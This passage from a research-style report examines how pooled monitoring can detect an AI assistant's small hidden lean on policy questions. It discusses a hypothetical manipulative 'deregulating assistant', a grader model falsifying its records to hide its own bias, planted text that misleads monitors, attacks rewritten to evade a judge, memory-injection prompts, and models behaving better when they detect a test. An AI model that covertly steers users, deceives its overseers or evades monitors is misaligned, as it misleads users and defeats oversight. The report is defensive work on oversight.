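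Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the scenarios in three ways. It read each session alone, all the sessions in one long log, or up to 50 messages that a separate program had ranked as the most surprising.

Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect. Another Claude model rewrote every session that the judge had flagged when reading it alone, and tried up to six times to get it past the judge. The rewrites had to keep concrete details, such as file names and web addresses, so the evidence connecting the sessions remained.

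| What the judge read | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms on attack-like innocent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions in full | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The judge did no better reading the full log than reading one session at a time, even though the longest log filled only about 15% of the model's context window. With the full log, it caught five of the twelve rewritten attacks that it had missed when reading sessions separately. But it also missed six that it had caught before, apparently because so many ordinary-looking messages surrounded the suspicious ones.

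Azarafrooz acknowledges that the numbers are too small to rank the three methods with confidence. The scenarios are also invented, every judge was the same model, and the benchmark comes from a single author at a company. Still, the results suggest that giving a model a large pile of conversations and asking whether anything is wrong is an unreliable way to pool evidence.

Selecting the most surprising messages wouldn't work for the deregulating assistant either, because its bill summaries aren't surprising. A memory that keeps only surprising messages also can't measure how often something happens. If a judge read the ten most one-sided answers out of 10,000, both the deregulating assistant and an honest one might look biased. To tell them apart, the monitor needs to count the other 9,990 answers too.

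### When the model is the suspect

Brown et al. and Azarafrooz tested monitors against people who misuse an AI model. If the model itself is manipulating users, the evidence is in its answers. The judges in Azarafrooz's benchmark read the messages users sent, so they would miss a slanted answer to an innocent question.

The monitor can also run overnight, because one slanted summary does very little and blocking it would hardly reduce the assistant's influence. A stolen password, by contrast, can do damage within minutes. The monitor can use a random sample of conversations, since detecting a lean of 5 points takes only about 1,230 per group. Someone looking for one group of hackers can't rely on a small sample, because it may miss all of their conversations.

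The response to an alarm would also differ. Anthropic could remove the accounts that Clio exposed, but if the deregulating assistant sets off an alarm, there are no accounts to remove, so the company has to investigate the model and perhaps retrain or withdraw it.

The most serious difference is that the monitor may have the same goal as the assistant it monitors. Companies often use their own models as monitors, as Anthropic did when it had Claude summarise conversations with Claude. If the deregulating assistant filled in the records of its own conversations, it could hide its bias with a few false entries. If 55 of every 100 answers about AI rules favoured looser rules and 45 favoured tighter ones, it would only have to record five of the 55 as favouring tighter rules to make the count even.

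A blind comparison with a baseline model reduces this risk. If the same dishonest grader recorded both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one, it would also misrecord one in eleven of the baseline's answers that favour looser rules. The baseline count would fall from 50 to about 45.5, so most of the lean would still show. But the grader might recognise its own style or tell the models apart some other way.

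A grader from another developer is less likely to share the goal, though it may still share a bias. People should also recheck a random sample of the records. In 1,000 records from the dishonest grader, they would find about 50 errors, all in the same direction. Rechecking is easier if each record includes simple questions that a person can answer without judging the whole summary, such as whether the costs come before the benefits.

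The suspect could also try to mislead an honest grader by planting text in its answers. Six people spent two months attacking the monitor built by Brown and colleagues, and some of them planted fake approvals in their conversations for the second model to read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Because an assistant could plant similar text, the grader should treat everything in a conversation as evidence and never as instructions.

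### Searching for an unknown lean

The monitor can only count sides that someone has defined, and an auditor may not know to check answers about AI rules. A language model could compare the suspect model's answers with a baseline model's and list possible differences.

If the model proposes enough differences, some will look convincing by chance. The solution is to look for differences in one half of the data and test them on the other half. A difference that arose by chance will usually disappear in the second half, while a real lean should remain. All of a user's sessions should go in the same half. Otherwise, a lobbyist who asks every week for arguments against a bill could produce the same false pattern in both halves.

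*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) used one language model to propose differences from small samples of two collections of text, and another to check them on larger samples. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, developed this method further. Their system saw only half of each collection, and the other half was for checking its proposals. They scored a proposed description by:

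*validity = share of collection A that fits the description − share of collection B that fits it*

If A contains the suspect's answers, B contains the baseline model's answers to the same requests, and the description is "favours looser AI rules", then the description's validity is the suspect's lean toward looser rules, relative to the baseline.

Zhong and colleagues also told the system what the analyst wanted to learn, which made it propose relevant differences 31% more often. An auditor could similarly ask for differences that might influence a reader's opinions or choices, rather than trivial ones such as punctuation.

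They warn that the method finds correlations, not causes. If one model's users are mostly founders and the other's are mostly students, the answers will differ even if the models are identical. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues avoid this problem in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) by giving both models the same prompts.

One method compares a model before and after a change. It sorts prompts into groups, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two versions differ. A second model then uses the description to predict which version wrote new, unlabeled answers. The description passes if the predictions are accurate enough. Because the method tests many descriptions, it applies a correction that aims to keep false ones to about 5% of those that pass. This is less strict than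 the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance that even one false description passes.

Pope and colleagues tested the method by instructing a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, with four runs for each. The search used prompts about other personas. In every run, the method produced at least one description that matched the hidden persona, and on average 65% of the groups of prompts led to a matching description.

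It also found unplanned changes. After an edit to ten facts in a small Llama model, a standard test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change in the model's general behaviour. But the search found that the edited model often drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edited facts concerned the Albanian capital. An auditor would need to make the same kind of discovery about the deregulating assistant, without knowing beforehand which subject to look for.

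The choice of prompts can determine whether the method finds anything. Pope and colleagues compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposed differences passed the test when the prompts were about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 passed when the prompts asked the models to complete factual passages. An auditor who had used only the first set would have concluded that the training had no side effects. Using one prompt per subject isn't enough, since Srivastav and colleagues found that hidden intentions appeared in a model's answers to some prompts but not others.

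A lean of 5 percentage points is also much harder to notice than a persona. We'd expect only one more answer in 20 to favour looser rules from the deregulating assistant than from an honest one. A model that reads 20 pairs has almost no chance of spotting this.

The proposing model could instead generate many possible directions from the records, such as "favours AI companies" or "discourages complaints to regulators". The monitor would count all of them in the first half of the data, and the auditor would then use the second half to test the 100 largest apparent leans. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, detecting a lean from 50% to 55% requires about 3,400 conversations per group in the second half.

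If the auditor can list all the directions before looking at any data, splitting the data may not save any conversations. Testing 10,000 listed directions on all the data would take about 5,500 conversations per group, compared with 6,800 for the two halves together. The advantage of splitting is that the auditor can discover a direction nobody had thought to list.

### Planting a known lean

To learn what the monitor can catch, its builders need test conversations in which they know the size of the lean. One way to make them, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, is to instruct a model to promote an option that it wouldn't otherwise recommend. A tester could add that instruction to only some of the conversations:

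*planted lean = share of conversations with the instruction × (rate with the instruction − rate without it)*

In that experiment, telling the nine open-source models to promote an option covertly raised the rate by 12.3 points. The table below shows how often a test that compares 10,000 conversations with 10,000 baseline conversations should then raise an alarm, if it makes no mistakes about which option each reply pushes:

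| Planted lean | Share of conversations with the instruction | Expected share of trials with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| 0.5 points | 4% | 26% |
| 1 point | 8% | 64% |
| 2 points | 16% | 99% |
| 5 points | 41% | Almost 100% |

If the monitor catches the 1-point lean in only 30% of trials, it is losing evidence, most likely when it fills in the records. The trials without a lean show whether false alarms are as rare as the builders intended.

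An instruction to promote something may also change a model's wording, which would make the lean easier to detect than one learned in training. A tester can avoid this by selecting among an honest model's answers. The tester uses the model's first answer in nine conversations out of ten, and in the tenth keeps asking until an answer favours looser rules. This raises the share of such answers from 50% to 55%, though the honest model wrote all of them. The method also works with a model that refuses to follow hidden goals.

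The builders should also plant other leans, including some that affect only officials and some that consist only of omissions. They should train a few models to have a lean, since an auditor of a real model would be looking for one learned in training. The people who run the monitor shouldn't know which trials contain a lean, or on what subject.

None of this should happen in conversations with real users, because it would manipulate them. The company can instead give the test model old or invented requests and not release the answers.

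These trials can easily make the monitor look better than it is. If the tester compares the model with planted manipulation to the same model without it, the baseline is perfect, which it won't be in real use. The trials should therefore use the same kind of substitute baseline the monitor will use after release, such as an older version of the model.

The monitor must catch a certain kind of lean in 29 trials out of 29 before its builders can say, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 90% of such leans. A monitor that caught only 90% of them would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 29.

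### What a developer could then claim

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tests with planted leans can't support the claim that a model has no influence goal. They could support a narrower claim, such as this one:

*On each of 200 listed questions, if the model favours the named side at least 2 percentage points more often than the baseline model does, the monitor will raise an alarm within a week with a probability of at least 90%, and it will raise about one false alarm a year.*

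With a sound baseline and accurate records, this would take about 31,000 conversations per group per question each week. The deregulating assistant has about 38,000 a week on AI rules, so the company could support the claim for that subject. For less popular questions, it would have to allow more time or accept that a larger lean could go undetected.

The claim doesn't cover questions that aren't on the list. Azarafrooz likewise writes that a score on the cross-session benchmark doesn't support claims about detection rates in real traffic or about kinds of attack that the benchmark leaves out. A company should also state which forms of influence its monitor records. If the monitor doesn't record the order of paragraphs, the claim doesn't cover an assistant that persuades people by putting the drawbacks first.

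The company must then show that it can tolerate whatever the monitor might miss. A lean just under 2 points would tilt about 40,000 of the deregulating assistant's two million conversations a year toward deregulation. If half of those were with people who opposed deregulation, and each was as persuasive as a full conversation in the DeepMind experiments, about 2,800 people would change their minds. A monitor that also kept a yearly total could catch smaller leans if its baseline was accurate enough.

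The evidence behind the claim also goes out of date. After an update to the assistant or the grader, the builders need to repeat the trials, because the records may contain different errors.

Finally, the safety case has to specify what the company will do when the monitor raises an alarm, who will investigate, and whether the model stays in use in the meantime. If the company would change nothing after an alarm, even a monitor that catches 90% of leans would not make the model safer.

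## Who can see enough conversations, and what does it cost in privacy?

Only the developer of an assistant is likely to see enough real conversations to detect a lean of a few percentage points. It also has the most to lose from finding one. Businesses, auditors, regulators and users can each check part of the developer's work, but they see far fewer conversations, or only ones they made up themselves.

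### What each observer can see

The table shows the smallest lean that each observer would probably detect in the deregulating assistant. It assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm, 80% power, an equal number of conversations with a sound baseline model, and no errors in judging which side an answer favours. The conversation counts are invented.

| Observer | Conversations about AI rules | Smallest lean it would probably detect |
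|---|---|---|
| Developer with a year of traffic | 2,000,000 | 0.12 points |
| Auditor with test accounts | 10,000 | 1.8 points |
| Lobbying firm whose staff use the assistant | 2,000 | 3.9 points |
| Researcher with 10,000 donated chat histories | 200 | 12 points |
| Twenty users comparing notes | 20 | 34 points |

The developer can also compare conversations across its business customers. A slant that appears in only one customer's conversations probably comes from that customer's instructions, while one that appears across all customers more likely comes from the model. But a developer that finds a hidden goal in its main product may have to withdraw the product, which gives it a reason to accept an innocent explanation too quickly.

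An organization that builds the assistant into its own software sees only its own users, though it often knows who they are. A ministry, for example, can tell which questions came from the officials drafting a bill. The organization also writes the system prompt, so it can check whether those instructions caused the slant. But the organization may also be the manipulator, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

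An auditor with test accounts can ask as many questions as the budget allows and change one detail at a time. But the auditor doesn't know what real users ask, and the assistant may behave better if it recognises a test.

Donated chat histories contain real conversations, but few on any one subject. If 2% of users bring up AI rules once in a year, 10,000 donors would provide about 200 relevant conversations, and detecting a 5-point lean would take more than 60,000 donors. Donors aren't typical users, and their chats may include things others told them in confidence. Still, a donor can provide histories from several companies' assistants, while no single developer can see all of them.

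Users who compare their conversations will notice only a very large slant. Escrowed complaints could bring more users together, mainly to give investigators leads. A regulator starts with no conversations, so what it can see depends on its legal powers.

### Conversations that leave no record

A monitor can combine only data that someone has kept, or counts it made before the data was deleted. The next table gives the main retention terms in 2026, from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Businesses use an API to build a model into their own software.

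| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | If the user allows training: up to 5 years, without identifying details. If flagged as a violation: up to 2 years |
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Temporary chats: 72 hours. Chats that a person has reviewed: up to 3 years |
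| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Nothing kept for approved zero-retention customers |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Nothing kept under a zero-retention agreement. If flagged: up to 2 years |

These terms have further exceptions for legal and security reasons. Anthropic also keeps the safety scores of flagged chats for up to seven years, much longer than it keeps the chats.

Thirty days of conversations is enough to detect a lean on a popular subject. The deregulating assistant has about 164,000 conversations about AI rules in that time, so a monitor could detect a lean of 0.4 points. On a subject with 100 conversations a month, detecting a lean of 5 points would take about a year, so the monitor would have to keep its own records or tallies after the developer had deleted the text.

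Zero-retention customers create a more serious gap in monitoring. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. Like other single-conversation monitors, they miss manipulation that is visible only across conversations.

Anthropic tried to close this gap in June 2026 by requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through.

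CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that business customers objected and that Anthropic changed its policy within three months. Under its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the monitoring data can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The 30-day minimum remains the default, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models while it introduces the new system.

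OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert, not the text. Both companies built these systems mainly to catch customers who misuse a model, although OpenAI also mentions AI agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop.

A developer could adapt such a system to count which side the answers favour, but the alerts would have to work differently. A ministry with 200 conversations about AI rules can't detect a small lean in its own data, so each customer's system would have to send its totals to somebody who could add them up.

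This gap matters out of proportion to its share of traffic, because ministries, banks and law firms have strong reasons to insist on zero retention, and their staff write rules or advise the people who do. If the deregulating assistant inferred from a system prompt that it was working for a ministry, it could slant its answers toward deregulation only in those conversations.

The developer could compile statistics on these conversations without keeping them. The monitor would grade each answer as the assistant produced it, grade a baseline model's answer to the same request, add both results to a tally and delete the text. Anthropic already keeps safety-classifier results from zero-retention customers, which is a partial precedent. But with this method, nobody could reread the conversations after an alarm, or regrade them if the monitor turned out to be biased.

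Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. When people run these models on private hardware, their conversations never reach the developer, and nobody can pool them. These models are easier to test, though, since an auditor can run them without limit and keep every old version as a baseline.

People also spread their questions over several services. An official might use the assistant that favors deregulation on a phone, in office software and through a search engine, and the developer may not know that the three users are the same person. This hardly affects the estimate of the assistant's lean, because the answers on each service still show it. But it hides how much influence the model has over that official, and it makes one person's sessions look like independent evidence.

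### How three shifts came to light

Three recent cases involved a change in what assistants told many users. The causes were a training mistake, an edited system prompt and companies promoting themselves, and none of the cases shows a model pursuing a goal of its own.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

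The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting even delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI had pooled data before the release, but the data measured whether users were pleased, which flattery tends to achieve. The company had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which probably contributed to the problem. Comparing how often the new and previous versions agreed with users might have revealed the change before release. User ratings would also be misleading for the deregulating assistant, because a founder who dislikes regulation may give its slanted summary a thumbs-up.

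Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals were clearly different from the ones it wanted. That fairly describes a failure in training, but flattery like this model's doesn't steer users towards any one outcome.

The second case took a few hours. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounts that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Users noticed and shared screenshots. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning.

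Grok posts its replies publicly on X, so users could compare them, and they needed no baseline to see that a reply about South African farmers didn't belong in a conversation about baseball. The deregulating assistant answers in private and talks about regulation only when somebody asks, which makes its manipulation harder to notice.

Afterwards, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Published prompts would let outsiders look for the kind of change that caused this incident, but they wouldn't reveal a goal that a model had learned in training.

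Microsoft reported the third case in February 2026. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A click opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and also to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep such notes between sessions, so one click could influence later recommendations.

In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found links containing 50 of these prompts from 31 companies. They traced the practice to freely available tools, including one whose marketing promised a "presence in AI memory". They counted attempts, whether or not these changed an assistant's recommendations, and the effect varied between assistants.

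A monitor that pools conversations could easily have missed these prompts. The companies promoted different products, and only to people who had clicked, so the overall share of recommendations for any one product might barely have changed. Microsoft found the prompts by examining how they entered the assistant's memory, so it didn't need to pool anyone's chats. For a goal learned in training, the equivalent would be to examine the training data.

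In the first two cases, users could recognise the behaviour in single replies and reported it within hours or days. Neither case suggests that users would notice a lean of a few points.

### Protecting the totals

Differential privacy is a method for publishing totals that reveal very little about any one person. In 2006, Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith showed how to do this by adding random noise, scaled to the most that one person could change the result. The published result must satisfy:

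*chance of a result with a person's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it*

The same must hold with the two chances swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a certain official was in the data could be at most 73% sure after seeing the total.

For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a bell curve:

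*standard deviation of the noise = √2 × most conversations one user can contribute / ε*

Suppose the monitor counts how many of a million answers open with the cost of compliance, and expects 10% to do so. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 300. The noise added for privacy at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 if each user contributes one conversation, and about 28 if each user may contribute 20. Because the two sources of variation are independent, their squared standard deviations add, so even the larger noise raises the total standard deviation only from 300 to about 301.

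The monitor can publish counts for 10,000 subjects without adding more noise to each, provided each conversation enters only one count, because one user can still change the counts by no more than 20 in total. But the limit of 20 has to cover the whole period. If it resets every week, the guarantee after a year could weaken to ε = 52, which gives essentially no protection.

Noise matters more in small groups. In the earlier example of 250 officials, the noise would reduce the evidence of a 5-point lean from about seven standard deviations to about 5.5. The lean would still be detectable, but for a group of ten officials the noise would be larger than the chance variation.

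Clio, Anthropic's clustering system, protects privacy less formally, by instructing the model that summarises each conversation to leave out names, locations and phone numbers. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces this instruction. The protection depends on how well the model follows it, and *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests such summaries for leaked private details. *Urania* (2025) proposes a system for summarising chatbot use with a differential-privacy guarantee that doesn't depend on how the language model behaves.

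### Storing the records and reading the conversations

Adding noise to the totals therefore has little downside, but it doesn't protect the underlying records, which anyone with access can still read. Most of the loss of privacy comes from that access.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, can protect part of each record. The monitor randomly stores the side an answer favoured 73% of the time and the opposite side otherwise. Nobody can then be sure from a single record which side the answer favoured, and the protection for that entry is again ε = 1. This shrinks a measured lean of 5 points to 2.3, so the monitor needs about 5,800 conversations per group instead of 1,230. The deregulating assistant has that many in little more than a day. The record still shows the subject and the user's occupation, though, and these may be more revealing than the side the answer took.

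A company may also have to keep conversations that it promised to delete. In 2025, a court order in a lawsuit by the *New York Times* required OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. VentureBeat reports that this included temporary chats and chats that users had deleted themselves, and that many users were angry when they found out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" like the confidentiality of talking to a doctor or a lawyer, but no such privilege protected the chats from the order.

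After an alarm, investigators will want to read conversations. Anthropic's staff cannot, by default, read the conversations retained for its covered models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one, for example when an automated system has flagged it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. OpenAI reserves the right to end a customer's zero retention to investigate severe risks, and then to have people review flagged content.

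These rules suit misuse, where the flagged user may have done something wrong. An alarm about a lean in the model's answers implicates the model and doesn't flag any particular conversation, so investigators would have to read a random sample of conversations with people who had done nothing suspicious. They would learn very little from each one.

Investigators should start with invented requests. If an assistant suspected of favouring looser rules also does so when a tester asks it to summarise a bill, nobody needs to read a real user's chat. If the bias doesn't appear in tests, investigators could ask some users for permission, or have software replace the personal details in real requests before anyone reads them. They would need to read unaltered conversations only if the bias depended on the details the software replaced.

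### Is the monitoring justified?

The main argument for monitoring is that users cannot protect themselves. A person who gets one slanted summary has nothing to compare it with, while the developer can compare thousands. The developer also stores most consumer chats already, so counting which side the answers favour reveals little beyond what it could already look up. Monitoring also differs from most surveillance because its purpose is to check the model.

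The records would still contain personal information. To find a slant that affects only officials, the monitor has to record who is an official and what they seem to think. A file of people's occupations and views on regulation would interest employers, political parties and governments. EU data protection law gives special protection to information that reveals political opinions. Users who know about such a file may stop asking about sensitive subjects, even if nobody opens it.

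The records could also help a manipulator. If they show which kinds of answer persuade which kinds of user, the developer or someone who steals the data could use them to persuade people more effectively. The monitor can reduce this risk by recording what the assistant wrote but not how the user's opinion changed, because it can measure a lean without the opinion data.

How much surveillance a developer needs depends on what it wants to claim. Detecting a lean of 5 points requires checking 1,230 of the deregulating assistant's two million yearly conversations about AI rules, or 0.06%. To support the previous section's stricter safety claim, that a lean of 2 points would be detected within a week, the developer would have to check about 80% of each week's conversations on the subject. Testing with invented requests could reduce that share, but would miss a lean that appears only with real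 users.

Counting how often the AI favors each side in a small random sample of conversations seems easy to justify for a product with this much reach, if the developer keeps no identities and deletes the text early. Recording users' occupations and opinions is harder to justify, so a developer could reserve it for subjects where favoring one side in conversations with a few powerful people would do real damage, and use volunteers where possible.

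Either way, users have to trust the developer to report what it finds. Outsiders could at least test its monitor without reading users' chats, by running their own trials with deliberately planted biases.

### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if a technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

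Some cases are clear. Srivastav and colleagues mention reports that makers of mental-health applications prompted their products to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising, and they consider this a direct violation.

The ban is much harder to apply to the deregulating assistant. A regulator would have to show that putting costs before benefits is a manipulative technique, that it appreciably impaired users' decisions, and that significant harm was likely. A pooled monitor doesn't show which answers the assistant slanted, so it can't identify a user who was misled. The ban also covers harm to groups, which helps, but a regulator would still have to connect a slight slant to a significant harm. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI will remain difficult to enforce without new auditing methods.

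The Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its chapter on safety and security lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The chapter's description of manipulation includes influence on large populations or important decision-makers, particularly where people can't reasonably detect it.

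Signatories agree to evaluate models for these risks before release, keep monitoring them afterwards and report serious incidents. The Code lists privacy-preserving logging of a model's inputs and outputs as one example of monitoring. It doesn't require developers to count how often their models favour each side or to state how small a lean they could detect, so a developer could comply without building a pooled monitor.

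Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through the API or source code. The Code also asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their models. This access lets the Commission and the evaluators run as many tests as they like, but it doesn't show them real users' conversations, so they would be in much the same position as the auditor with test accounts.
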